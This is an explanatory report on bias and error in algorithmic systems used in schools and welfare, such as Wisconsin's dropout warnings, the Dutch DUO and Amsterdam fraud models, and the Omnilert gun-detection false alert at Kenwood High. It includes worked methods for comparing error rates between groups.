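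The southern state of Karnataka, by contrast, is applying one system to all government and aided schools. *Karnataka launches 'Nirantara' AI-based facial recognition attendance system for schools, PU colleges* (Sundararajan, 2026) reports that face-recognition attendance becomes compulsory there from the 2026–27 school year, after a trial in the Gadag district. Teachers use a mobile app that can record many pupils at once, which the state expects to save them time and make the figures more accurate. A year earlier, after a dispute over privacy, the state's education department had denied that it was moving towards a general roll-out. Careers360 reported at the time that the plan covered 5.2 million pupils in 52,686 schools. The approved budget is 21.6 million rupees, or roughly 410 rupees a school.

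A universal rule cannot single out a minority by design, which is an advantage over the madrasa order, but its errors can still affect some groups more than others. Privacy International's *Classrooms to be fitted with AI face-recognition to track student attendance* reports that the authorities also plan to use the system to verify who receives free midday meals. A child who depends on that meal could lose it if the system fails to recognise them. South First reports that face recognition has already disrupted Karnataka's rations for pregnant women and mothers, and quotes an activist who says that poor connections make the problem worse in remote areas.

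A coalition of 31 organisations asked the chief minister to cancel the school plan and warned that children's images could be misused. The government says the app encrypts each picture and converts it into a code that nobody can turn back into a face, The Independent reports. That protects against leaked photographs but doesn't prevent tracking, because the app must recognise the same child from day to day to record attendance. Sweden's data protection authority was stricter in 2019, when it fined a school board over a trial that registered 22 pupils by face for three weeks, according to Investigate Europe's *Blocked in Europe, deployed abroad*.

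### Pasco County: a trigger that the police wrote

A school may have a lenient trigger while someone else applies a harsher one to the same records. In 2020 the Tampa Bay Times described how the sheriff's office in Pasco County, north of Tampa, made the Florida list of potential future criminals. The office combined the rolls of most middle and high schools with the district's data on grades, absences and discipline, and with child-welfare records of abuse or violence at home. According to its intelligence manual, any one of these facts, such as a D or an F, was a sign that a child was more likely to become a criminal. The list had 420 names.

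The district held this information to spot pupils who were falling behind or might drop out. The superintendent told the newspaper he hadn't known that the sheriff was using it to look for future offenders. The sheriff's office told neither the pupils nor their parents. It defended the programme as a way for officers stationed in schools to offer guidance to children at risk, and some of those children may well have needed it. But bad grades are common and serious crime is rare, so a list built on such signs will have a low positive predictive value, meaning that most of the children it names would never have offended.

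In 2021 the US Department of Education opened an inquiry into whether the sharing broke federal privacy law. That year the district cut off the sheriff's access to the data, under pressure from the coalition that Ray and Boitey describe. The sheriff's office also ran a related programme in which deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people it had listed as likely offenders. In December 2024 the office settled a lawsuit over those visits and admitted that it had violated the plaintiffs' constitutional rights.

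### When fear keeps pupils at home

Fear of immigration officers can cause absences that no list of accepted excuses covers. A parent who keeps a child at home because officers were seen near the bus stop is unlikely to tell the school why, so the clerk records the absence as unexcused. After enough of these absences, the system triggers a letter or a visit from an attendance officer. This further contact with the authorities gives the family another reason to stay away. Their fear may be justified if the district shares its data with the police.

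There is good evidence for the first part of this loop. Camp and colleagues studied a north-eastern American district that they call "Liberty City" to protect its residents. They analysed about 1.35 million student-days (one pupil's status on one school day) from 2022–23 to 2024–25, comparing foreign-born with US-born pupils before and after January 20, 2025, when President Trump's second term began. This difference-in-differences design measures how the gap between the groups changed, so the effects of snow or influenza on both groups cancel out.

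The daily chance of absence rose by 2.2 percentage points for foreign-born pupils, or 37% above a base of 5.9%. This amounts to about two extra absences per pupil over the remaining 93 school days. Spikes around particular arrests were small and short, but the overall rise lasted until the end of the school year. It was largest in high school, at roughly three to six points depending on the grade, and close to zero among the youngest children. Older pupils may be deciding for themselves or may be more likely to lack secure status, but the study provides no way to distinguish these explanations.

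The estimate depends on how often the foreign-born pupils would otherwise have been absent. Over the whole school year their absence rate rose only slightly, from 8.9% to 9.3%, while that of US-born pupils fell from 11.3% to 9.7%. Much of the estimated effect therefore comes from foreign-born pupils not sharing in that improvement. Camp and colleagues defend the comparison by showing that the two groups' absence rates had moved in parallel in earlier years, and the gap closed in January, when enforcement intensified. That makes enforcement the most likely cause, though the evidence comes from only one district.

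Slungaard Mumma compares English learners with other pupils in more schools, but with cruder data from public attendance dashboards. In 506 Connecticut schools, the attendance of English learners fell by 0.23 percentage points relative to the others, which is less than half a day over a year. Chronic absence among them rose by 0.59 points, but this result nearly disappears when schools are weighted equally, so it is weak evidence. In 53 Rhode Island schools, daily absences among English learners rose by about 3.9%. They also rose in weeks when people searched Google more often for immigration enforcement. Similar comparisons between Black and white pupils, and between disabled and other pupils, showed no significant change.

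Camp and colleagues think studies reach different results mainly because most rely on weak proxies for immigrant pupils. Their own estimate shrinks when they replace birthplace with language. But even with current English-learner status as the proxy, absences in Liberty City rose by 22%, far more than in Rhode Island, so the places or the methods must differ as well. Birthplace gave the clearest result because it comes closest to showing who could be deported, and an immigration agency would value that field in a school's files for the same reason. About 200 pupils had no birthplace on record, perhaps because their families had declined to give it.

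Neither study shows that sanctions followed, because both measured absences and did not count warning letters, fines or court referrals. The closest evidence concerns school discipline in general, and it is mixed. Among the earlier work that Camp and colleagues review, one study found more suspensions and similar punishments after a 2018 workplace raid in Tennessee, while another found fewer disciplinary incidents in a large Florida district in 2025. The second half of the loop is therefore a reasonable inference from how triggers work, but it has not been measured. A pupil with one absence would reach Leila's threshold of three after two more, if the school excused none of them.

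A district can check whether this loop is real, because it holds the records that the researchers did not use. It could count how many pupils crossed each threshold before and after January 2025, which codes clerks had entered, and what the system then sent. If the loop is real, letters to immigrant families will have risen along with unexcused absences. The district could then suspend automatic letters temporarily and have someone the families trust phone them instead. Liberty City's experience suggests that the calls would have to continue for months. Absences there stayed high between arrests, even though the district had already forbidden staff to share undocumented pupils' information with federal agencies.

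A new absence code for "fear of immigration enforcement" would spare families the letter that unexcused absences trigger, but it would also identify them to anyone who later obtained the file. A general code such as "family circumstances" would excuse the absence without recording the reason.

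## Measuring whether a system errs more often for one group

Counting absence letters by group shows who receives them, but not how many were sent by mistake. Immigrant pupils may get more letters because they miss more school or because the system wrongly marks them absent more often, and a district would fix these problems differently. To tell them apart, the district has to compare the system's absence records with actual attendance for each group.

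To test for a difference between groups, a reviewer defines the event the system should detect, finds out in which cases it really happened, counts the true and false positives and negatives, calculates rates for each group, and checks whether chance could explain any gap. The arithmetic can be done in a spreadsheet, and the first two steps are the hardest.

### Defining the event and finding the truth

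The predicted event has to be something a second person could verify without seeing the system's output. "Did not graduate within four years" meets this standard, but "at risk" doesn't until someone specifies the danger, the period and who judges. Amsterdam built a model to find "investigation worthy" welfare applications and admitted that this label was open to interpretation, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. A loosely defined event can also bring past prejudice into the test. If teachers suspend one group more readily, a model that predicts suspensions will look accurate for that group.

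The reviewer then needs true outcomes for both the people the system flagged and the people it did not. Checking only the flagged pupils shows how many flags were wrong, but not how many pupils the system missed. The checker should not know which pupils were flagged, because seeing a red label may well sway a counsellor towards confirming it. Each pupil should count once, however many alerts they set off, because otherwise one pupil with thirty alerts could decide the result.

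### Four kinds of result

A hypothetical district has 10,000 pupils, 2,000 of them from a minority, and uses software to flag pupils at risk of self-harm. In each group, 2% of pupils are at risk, and the software flags 80% of them. Its false positive rate is 10% for the minority and 5% for everyone else.

| | Minority | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| At risk and flagged (true positives) | 32 | 128 |
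| At risk but not flagged (false negatives) | 8 | 32 |
| Not at risk but flagged (false positives) | 196 | 392 |
| Not at risk and not flagged (true negatives) | 1,764 | 7,448 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 25% |
| Share of the group flagged | 11.4% | 6.5% |

Overall accuracy, which a vendor might advertise, is close to useless when the event is rare. The software classifies 94% of pupils correctly, but software that never flagged anybody would classify 98% correctly.

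Minority pupils make up 20% of all pupils but account for 33% of the false alarms (196 of 588). Two thirds of the false alarms concern other pupils, so a board that judged by the number of complaints might not notice the problem. A counsellor who opens an alert about a minority pupil will find nothing wrong about six times in seven, compared with three times in four for other pupils. If the counsellor starts to take alerts about minority pupils less seriously, that will include the 32 correct ones.

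### How many pupils the test needs

When a group is small, its error rate can differ from another group's by chance. In a school with 60 minority pupils who are not at risk, six false alarms give a false alarm rate of 10%. If the true rate were 5%, six or more false alarms would still occur about 8% of the time.

Two conventions settle how large a test should be. A significance level of 5% means that if the groups' rates were really equal, the test would wrongly report a gap one time in 20. A power of 80% means that the test would detect a real gap of the stated size four times in five. For two false positive rates *a* and *b*, with average *m*, the number of not-at-risk pupils needed in each group is

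n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (a − b)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the two conventions. With rates of 5% and 10%, the bracket is 0.730 + 0.312, and the formula gives about 435 pupils per group. The imaginary district has enough pupils, and its 5-point gap has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the true gap probably lies between 3.6 and 6.4 points. A single school usually has too few pupils and would have to pool its results with other schools or earlier years. A school that finds no significant gap among 60 pupils has learned very little and should not report that the system treats both groups alike.

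Missed cases are much harder to compare than false alarms, because only pupils who are truly at risk can be missed. Detecting a difference between catching 80% of them in one group and 70% in the other takes about 294 at-risk pupils in each group. If 2% of pupils are at risk, that means 14,700 pupils per group, but the imaginary district has only 40 at-risk pupils in its minority group. It could establish that its false alarms are unequal and still have too few cases to tell whether its misses are.

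### Why the measures cannot all be equal

A fair system might be expected to have the same false positive rate, the same positive predictive value and the same share of cases caught in every group. When the underlying rates differ and the system makes mistakes, it cannot have all three. The counts in the table are tied together by one identity:

false positive rate = share caught × r ÷ (1 − r) × (1 − v) ÷ v

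Suppose that 2% of one group and 4% of another are truly at risk. In both groups, the software flags 80% of the people at risk, and 25% of its flags are correct (its positive predictive value). The false positive rate, the share of people not at risk who are flagged, must then be 4.9% in the first group and 10% in the second. Setting both false positive rates to 5% while still flagging 80% of those at risk would make the positive predictive value unequal instead, at about 25% in the first group and 40% in the second.

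A vendor can therefore truthfully answer a complaint about unequal false alarms by saying that its flags are equally reliable for everyone. That defence holds only if the underlying rates differ between groups, and someone has to show that they do. In the imaginary district both groups had the same underlying rate of 2%, so the gap in false alarms was not mathematically unavoidable, and the vendor could in principle remove it.

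A more accurate model can shrink several gaps between groups at once, although the identity rules out perfect equality on every measure. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it describes a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing one bias always increases another.

The measure should depend on what happens to the people a system flags. If a flag leads to a police visit or a delayed payment, the false positive rate matters most, because it is the chance that an innocent person is flagged. When a flag leads only to an offer of tutoring, missing pupils who need help is the more serious error, so the false negative rate matters more.

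### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin is a good place to test prediction software used in schools because the state records who graduates, whether or not the software flagged them. From 2012 to 2023 its education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating on time from more than 40 facts, including race, family income and test scores. Twice a year schools received a list of their pupils, each labelled green, yellow or red, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023).

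Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the risk labels that about 215,000 pupils received in eighth grade with whether they later graduated on time. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low risk did, as did 83% of those labelled moderate risk and just under 70% of those labelled high risk. The labels sorted pupils well, since those labelled high risk had roughly three times the ordinary 10% chance of not finishing on time. But as a prediction about an individual pupil, a high-risk label was still wrong more than two thirds of the time. The Markup's *Stitching Your Own Safety Net* (2023) reports that it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time.

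Some of those apparent errors could be successes, if a red label brought pupils help that worked. Perdomo and colleagues tested this by comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-off for a red label, who were nearly alike except for the label. The label seemed to raise on-time graduation by about 5 percentage points, with a range from −2 to 12. Even if the effect were 12 points, about 58% of red-labelled pupils would have graduated without the label, assuming that the effect near the cut-off holds for the others. Help therefore cannot account for most of the false alarms. Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* says the same research found no improvement for high-risk pupils, which is too definite because the range includes useful effects.

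Privacy International also reports that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white pupils, and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils. These figures presumably compare false positive rates, the share of eventual graduates whom the system had flagged. Perdomo and colleagues found another disparity that seems to run the opposite way. Among pupils with an actual 80% chance of graduating, white pupils scored around 0.35 and non-white pupils nearly 0.6, where a lower score meant a higher predicted risk. A school that helped pupils in order of predicted risk would have helped these white pupils before equally vulnerable non-white classmates.

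Both findings can be true because the groups graduated at different rates. In 2019–20, over 94% of white pupils graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black pupils. Many more Black pupils had low scores, so more of the Black pupils who went on to graduate had been labelled red, even though the scores were more lenient to non-white pupils at any given level of risk.

Which disparity harmed pupils depends on what schools did with the labels. If a red label brought tutoring, the ranking put non-white pupils at a disadvantage. If it lowered teachers' expectations, the false alarms hurt Black pupils most. The state recommended that schools begin with the high-risk pupils, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state prescribed no response to the scores and that nobody systematically collected data on what schools did. The test therefore couldn't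 show how the errors affected pupils.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction defended its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), in a statement quoted by PBS Wisconsin, as a way to use the past to predict the future and so change course in the present. It withdrew the scores on October 12, 2023, telling district administrators in a letter that it wanted to explore data tools that would meet the current needs of staff and students. According to *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the department's web page for school staff, it is evaluating the system's future and districts should use local data in the meantime.

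Perdomo and colleagues suggest choosing pupils by facts about their school and district, such as size, budget and average income, instead of scoring each pupil. In Wisconsin, where five schools accounted for 10% of dropouts, this would have directed help at least as well as the individual scores. It would also spare each child a risk label that a later recipient could misuse, as the Pasco County sheriff did with grades. The result depends on how sharply Wisconsin's districts divide by income and race, and they caution against applying it to a place like New York City.

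### The Dutch student grants: missing labels and missing outcomes

Most reviewers will have worse data than Wisconsin's. The Dutch student-finance agency (DUO) paid a larger grant to students who lived away from their parents, and it tried to find students who falsely claimed to do so. From 2012 to 2023, a simple algorithm gave each student a risk score from 0 to 180. Vocational students scored higher than university students, younger students higher than older ones, and students registered near their parents higher than those far away. Staff then went down the list and chose whom to investigate. An investigation could include a home visit.

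The agency did not record ethnicity, which the minister said made it hard to check for bias, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023). Statistics Netherlands, which already held the sensitive data, matched the agency's students to their own and their parents' countries of birth and returned only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit the agency had engaged, used those totals to follow the 2014 grant holders through each step.

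| Step, 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| All holders of the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk by the algorithm | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Chosen by staff for a home visit | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating, 6.2 times as likely to be on the list for a visit, and three times as likely to get a visit that found nothing. These differences could arise without a field for origin because other fields acted as proxies for it. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of students in the lowest level of vocational education, compared with 13.2% at university. They also made up 42.1% of students who lived within a kilometre of their parents but at a different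 postcode. Age worked slightly in the group's favour because its members tended to be older, but not enough to offset the effects of education level and distance from parents.

The agency could also defend itself with the same totals. They imply that about 60% of the visits to students with a non-European migration background found misuse, against about 17% of the visits to everyone else. Judged by this share, the positive predictive value, the agency had weaker grounds for checking the other students. But it placed a far heavier burden on honest students with a migration background, so the two measures conflict in real data. The defence would be strong if two things were certain.

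Using misuse findings by DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, to compare error rates between groups assumes that those findings were correct. DUO did not need hard evidence to withdraw a grant, and a few talks with the neighbours sometimes sufficed, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). It lost one in four of the court cases that students brought, and nearly all of those students had a migration background. The comparison also requires knowing how common misuse was among the 99% of students whom nobody visited. DUO had checked random samples in 2014 and 2017, but Algorithm Audit judged them too small to show whether misuse differed by origin. Without that rate, checking one group more often produces more findings in that group, which then seem to justify the checking. A model trained on such findings would learn the pattern as if it reflected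 a real difference in misuse.

A reviewer who has outcomes only for flagged people can still divide the number of wrong flags in each group by the size of that group. Algorithm Audit reached its factor of three this way. When the event is rare, this share is very close to the false positive rate. In the imaginary district, it would be 9.8% and 4.9% instead of 10% and 5%. This share does not measure missed cases, which require a random sample of unflagged people. In the imaginary district, a sample of 500 would contain about two of the 40 pupils the software missed.

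A reviewer without access to a statistics office can first look for groups with unusual results and then check who is in them. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on the same students. A program repeatedly split them by type of education, age and distance to find clusters with unusual rates of high-risk ratings, and set aside a fifth of the data to test whether the differences were real. In one of the three clusters, 50% of students were rated high-risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two. Based on national statistics, an estimated 41% of that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% of the others.

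This is encouraging, but the agency's algorithm was an easy test. It used only three facts about each student, and the program clustered students by the same three, so it was almost certain to recover the rule. The link to origin still came from the national statistics. In a district without such figures, a reviewer using this method would learn which pupils to ask about, but not whether they belonged to a minority.

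Surnames or home language can replace the missing label, but errors in these proxies can make the measured gap smaller. If the imaginary district used a language list of 2,000 pupils, of whom 1,500 belonged to the minority, the measured false positive rates would be about 8.8% and 5.3%, and the gap would shrink from 5 points to 3.4. Camp and colleagues saw a similar weakening when they used language instead of birthplace. The true gap is therefore probably larger than the one measured with a poor proxy, provided the proxy's errors are unrelated to the system's.

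After journalists reported the pattern, the minister suspended the algorithm and ordered checks by random sample only, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm*. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. The Dutch data protection authority found that the risk factors were based on "experience and common sense" without objective justification, according to DataGuidance. DUO had also failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024). By then, the algorithm had scored more than 350,000 students.

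### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

In 2019, Amsterdam began developing a model called Smart Check to screen welfare applications, hoping to do better than the Dutch authorities who had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud in the childcare benefits scandal. The model scored each application on 15 facts, such as earlier benefits and total assets, and left out nationality, gender and age. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

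The city tested the model on old applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained the results by nationality and computed four measures for the first version.

| Measure, first version | Not Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
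| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the fourth. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants counted as worthy of investigation, and the measures must conflict when these rates differ. The rates came from human judgements, so part of the difference may have been bias.

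The city chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to investigation-worthy cases if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one, and doing the reverse for cases in which nothing was wrong. The gap by nationality nearly vanished, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that fixing the average for migrants could leave a subgroup such as migrant women no better off.

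In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, since more than half of the training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of beneficiaries. A low threshold would explain the extra flags but not why the bias reversed.

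Chance may explain some of the gap. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged a tenth of the men, a 22% gap would mean about 18 more women than men were wrongly flagged, which chance could produce. A pilot of that size could show that the model was not saving work, but it was a weak test of the model's fairness, whatever the result. The city stopped the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

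### Whether human selection is any better

Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics quoted by the Pulitzer Center, asks why AI systems should have to meet a higher standard than people. Amsterdam is one of the few places that measured the errors of both. Its caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, the opposite of the first model's pattern. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to those caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision", and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Anke van der Vliet, who sat on a council of welfare recipients that opposed the model, agrees that the old process discriminated and says her council had always said so.

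The comparison is limited to the trial before the pilot. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. Before the pilot, the city claimed in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model was better than staff at spotting applications worth investigating and fairer on almost every sensitive characteristic, but live use supported neither claim.

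The student grants give stronger evidence against human selection. Among students with the same high-risk rating in 2014, staff were 5.5 times as likely to choose those with a non-European background as those of Dutch origin. In 2019 the algorithm was slightly less likely to rate students with a non-European background high risk, but staff still chose them 3.6 times as often. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. However, work instructions told staff to skip student houses and to look at whether a student was registered with relatives, and such instructions can act as proxies just as an algorithm's inputs do. Staff also worked from a list that the algorithm had ordered, so the figures do not show what either would have done alone.

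A reviewer can rerun software on old files and count its errors, which is not possible with a caseworker's past judgements. This advantage matters only if someone does the count. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

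Random checks avoid both kinds of selection because each person has the same chance of a visit, but they waste effort. The welfare recipients' council in Amsterdam put fraud at around 3% of applications, and at that rate 97 of every 100 random checks would disturb somebody who had done nothing wrong. Adding a smaller random sample to the usual selection would waste less effort and supply the underlying rates that the student-grant agency lacked. Telling a 3% rate of misuse from a 6% rate takes about 750 random checks in each group. To compare two groups, the agency would have needed a little over half of its 2,810 visits in 2014, or a tenth of that number each year for about five years.

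## Checking an alert before anyone acts on it: weapon cameras and scanned school accounts

A false alert does harm only when someone acts on it. Schools that use gun-detection cameras, or programs that scan pupils' messages, usually have several people check an alert before it reaches the police, and careful reviewers can make a poor detector tolerable. But reviewers can also judge an alert correctly and fail to pass on their conclusion, as happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, in October 2025.

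### From a camera image to a police car

Baltimore County Public Schools began using Omnilert, gun-detection software from a Virginia company of the same name, in 2023, and all 165 schools had it by the following spring. The software searches images from cameras the schools already owned. An alert goes through five steps, according to the school system's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) and Matthews's *What is Omnilert?* (2026).

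1. The software finds an object that resembles a firearm and estimates how likely it is to be one.
2. If the estimate is high enough, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image and either discard it or forward it.
3. Staff in the district's Department of School Safety look again and validate or cancel the alert.
4. Principals and other staff receive the alert, and any cancellation, for awareness only.
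5. If the department has validated the alert, it asks the county police to respond.

Only Omnilert's monitors and the school safety department are meant to make decisions about an alert. Principals get the same image on their phones and have no assigned role, but they can still call the police.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated the system after the Kenwood incident and found that the monitoring stage filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, Matthews reports. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flags would reach the district, and fewer than four would require a call to the police.

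Lawyers for the Kenwood pupils cite the same investigation to support their claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that the inspector general did not quite find this, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Whether those alerts count as mistakes depends on what the reviewer defines as a correct alert. Under either definition, an alert has a very low positive predictive value as a reason to send police.

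This also makes the software's score at Kenwood misleading. According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. If most alerts with such a score turn out to be harmless, the 90% is better understood as a measure of how closely the image resembled a gun than as the chance that a gun was there. The inspector general's figures don't separate alerts by score, so nobody outside the company can say how often a 90% alert is right. A principal who reads the number on a phone can hardly be expected to discount it.

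The central office also sees far more alerts than any one principal does, so a principal is more likely to be frightened by one. The Baltimore Banner reports that staff have received thousands since 2023. If that means 4,000 over two years, the central office saw five or six a day, almost none of them serious, while the average principal saw about one a month.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

On the evening of October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, then 16, and three friends, all of them Black, were waiting outside the school for a lift home from football practice. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that he had finished a bag of Doritos and put the empty packet in his pocket. The inspector general described an item that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers, at an angle, near hip or pocket level, which is consistent with Allen's account. The timeline below comes from the district, except for the number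 of recipients, which comes from the inspector general.

| Time | What happened | Status of the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert, which reaches 15 people | Under review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police department facilitator look at the image and find no threat | Cancelled |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct | Cancelled 11 minutes earlier |
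| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon | Cancelled 17 minutes earlier |

The pupils describe a slightly faster response in their complaint, saying six police cars had surrounded them by 7:21, according to Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026). Dispatch logs and body camera footage should show which account is right, though the difference matters little to the argument.

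Allen said that officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him, bent him over the bonnet of a police car and searched him, and found only the packet. His friends say that officers handcuffed and searched them too. The pupils allege that as the police left, a corporal told them "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem". The remark indicates how dangerous the stop was, since a frightened sixteen-year-old might well have run.

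The inspector general's account makes the principal, the obvious person to blame, look less at fault. She opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the boy's hand. The investigators found that viewing the image this way could cause someone to overlook the separate text cancelling the alert. She also tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds. A principal who saw what looked like a gun in a pupil's hand and did nothing would be open to much worse criticism.

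The pupils allege in their complaint that she never acknowledged the cancellation or checked whether the alert was still active, and that she later texted colleagues "It was a bag of chips" with crying-laughing emojis. No court has tested these claims.

Whatever the principal should have done, the message lost information each time somebody passed it on. Three officials knew that the image showed no gun. The resource officer received a screenshot without that judgement, and the officers who drove to the school had a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Ten of the 15 people who received the original alert worked for the police department, so the department had been notified of the cancellation while its officers were on the way. The timing made the problem worse, because the after-hours practice was to call the precinct, whereas during the school day the resource officer might have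 walked outside and looked.

The informal route was also too slow to be much use in a real emergency. If the image had shown a gun, the safety department could have called the police at 7:06. The principal's report went out at 7:17, so it would have helped only if the reviewers had wrongly cancelled a real threat. That possibility is a reason to let principals challenge a cancellation, but they can do so by calling the reviewers. The district has since told administrators to contact its safety or school directors if they have concerns.

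### What the inspector general examined

The inspector general opened the investigation after several complaints, some alleging that the software flagged disadvantaged pupils and pupils of colour more than others. The office concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias". According to The Baltimore Banner, the reason given was that the software does not consider a person's race or gender and responds only to a moving object. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports that the office found no evidence of bias.

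This reasoning does not fully support its conclusion. The Dutch student-grant algorithm had no field for origin either, and its results were still unequal. A gun detector could also err unequally if, for example, it judged the outline of a dark object less accurately against a dark hand in poor light. The Kenwood alert came after sunset, and an Omnilert spokesperson blamed it on problems with the image, including the lighting on the packet. None of this shows that the software is biased. Testing for bias would require comparing error rates by race, and neither The Baltimore Banner nor WMAR mentions a comparison of alerts by race.

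The district could count alerts by race from its own files. It could draw 400 forwarded alerts at random, have someone note the apparent race of the person in each image, and compare the result with enrolment at the schools the alerts came from. If 30% of the pupils at those schools were Black, about 120 of the alerts should be about Black pupils, and chance would seldom push that figure above 138. Enrolment is only a rough guide to who passes the cameras, because some pupils, such as football players who wait outside in the evening, may be on film more than their classmates. Even a rough count would be better evidence than the absence of a race field.

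Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. He asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white. Examining the software could not answer that, because the question is about the principal's decision. A single incident cannot answer it either, because it offers no comparison with white pupils in the same situation. A district could look for a pattern by recording, for every alert, who was in the picture and whether staff cancelled the alert or called the police.

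One incident is much stronger evidence about the procedure, because a single case proves that a cancelled alert could bring armed police to a school. The procedure should prevent this, however rarely it happens. The investigators also found that the school system had held only a few meetings about alerts and given no individual training. Staff said that administrators were trained in person before the system went live, but the office could not confirm this because nobody produced attendance records.

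The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same thing, and hold training twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators in November 2025. The app is probably the most useful of these measures, because an app can put the word "cancelled" across the image, while training depends on people remembering it when they are frightened. Neither would stop someone from forwarding a screenshot taken before the cancellation.

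### The Kenwood lawsuit

On November 17, 2026, Allen and his friends Yui-Osa Ogbeide, Devon Thompson Jr. and Keith Winfield III sued in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation* lists the defendants as the company, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials. According to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), the legal grounds include negligence, the Fourth and Fourteenth Amendments, Maryland's declaration of rights, and Section 1983, the federal statute that lets people sue officials for violating their constitutional rights.

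Each defendant faces a different accusation. The pupils say that Omnilert's monitors looked at the image, missed the mistake and forwarded it, so their complaint is about human review as well as the software. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their claim that school officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That seems too strong, because the district had a protocol and the reviewers followed it within two minutes. The better criticism is that the protocol did not bind anyone outside the safety office. The pupils accuse the police of an unlawful stop and search. Officers detained four people over one object in one person's hand, and the Lawyers' Committee argues that they should need separate grounds to suspect each person.

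The pupils want compensatory and punitive damages. They also want an order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert, or anything like it, until they have adequate procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The order is the more important remedy for other schools, because it would make use of the system depend on how staff handle its alerts.

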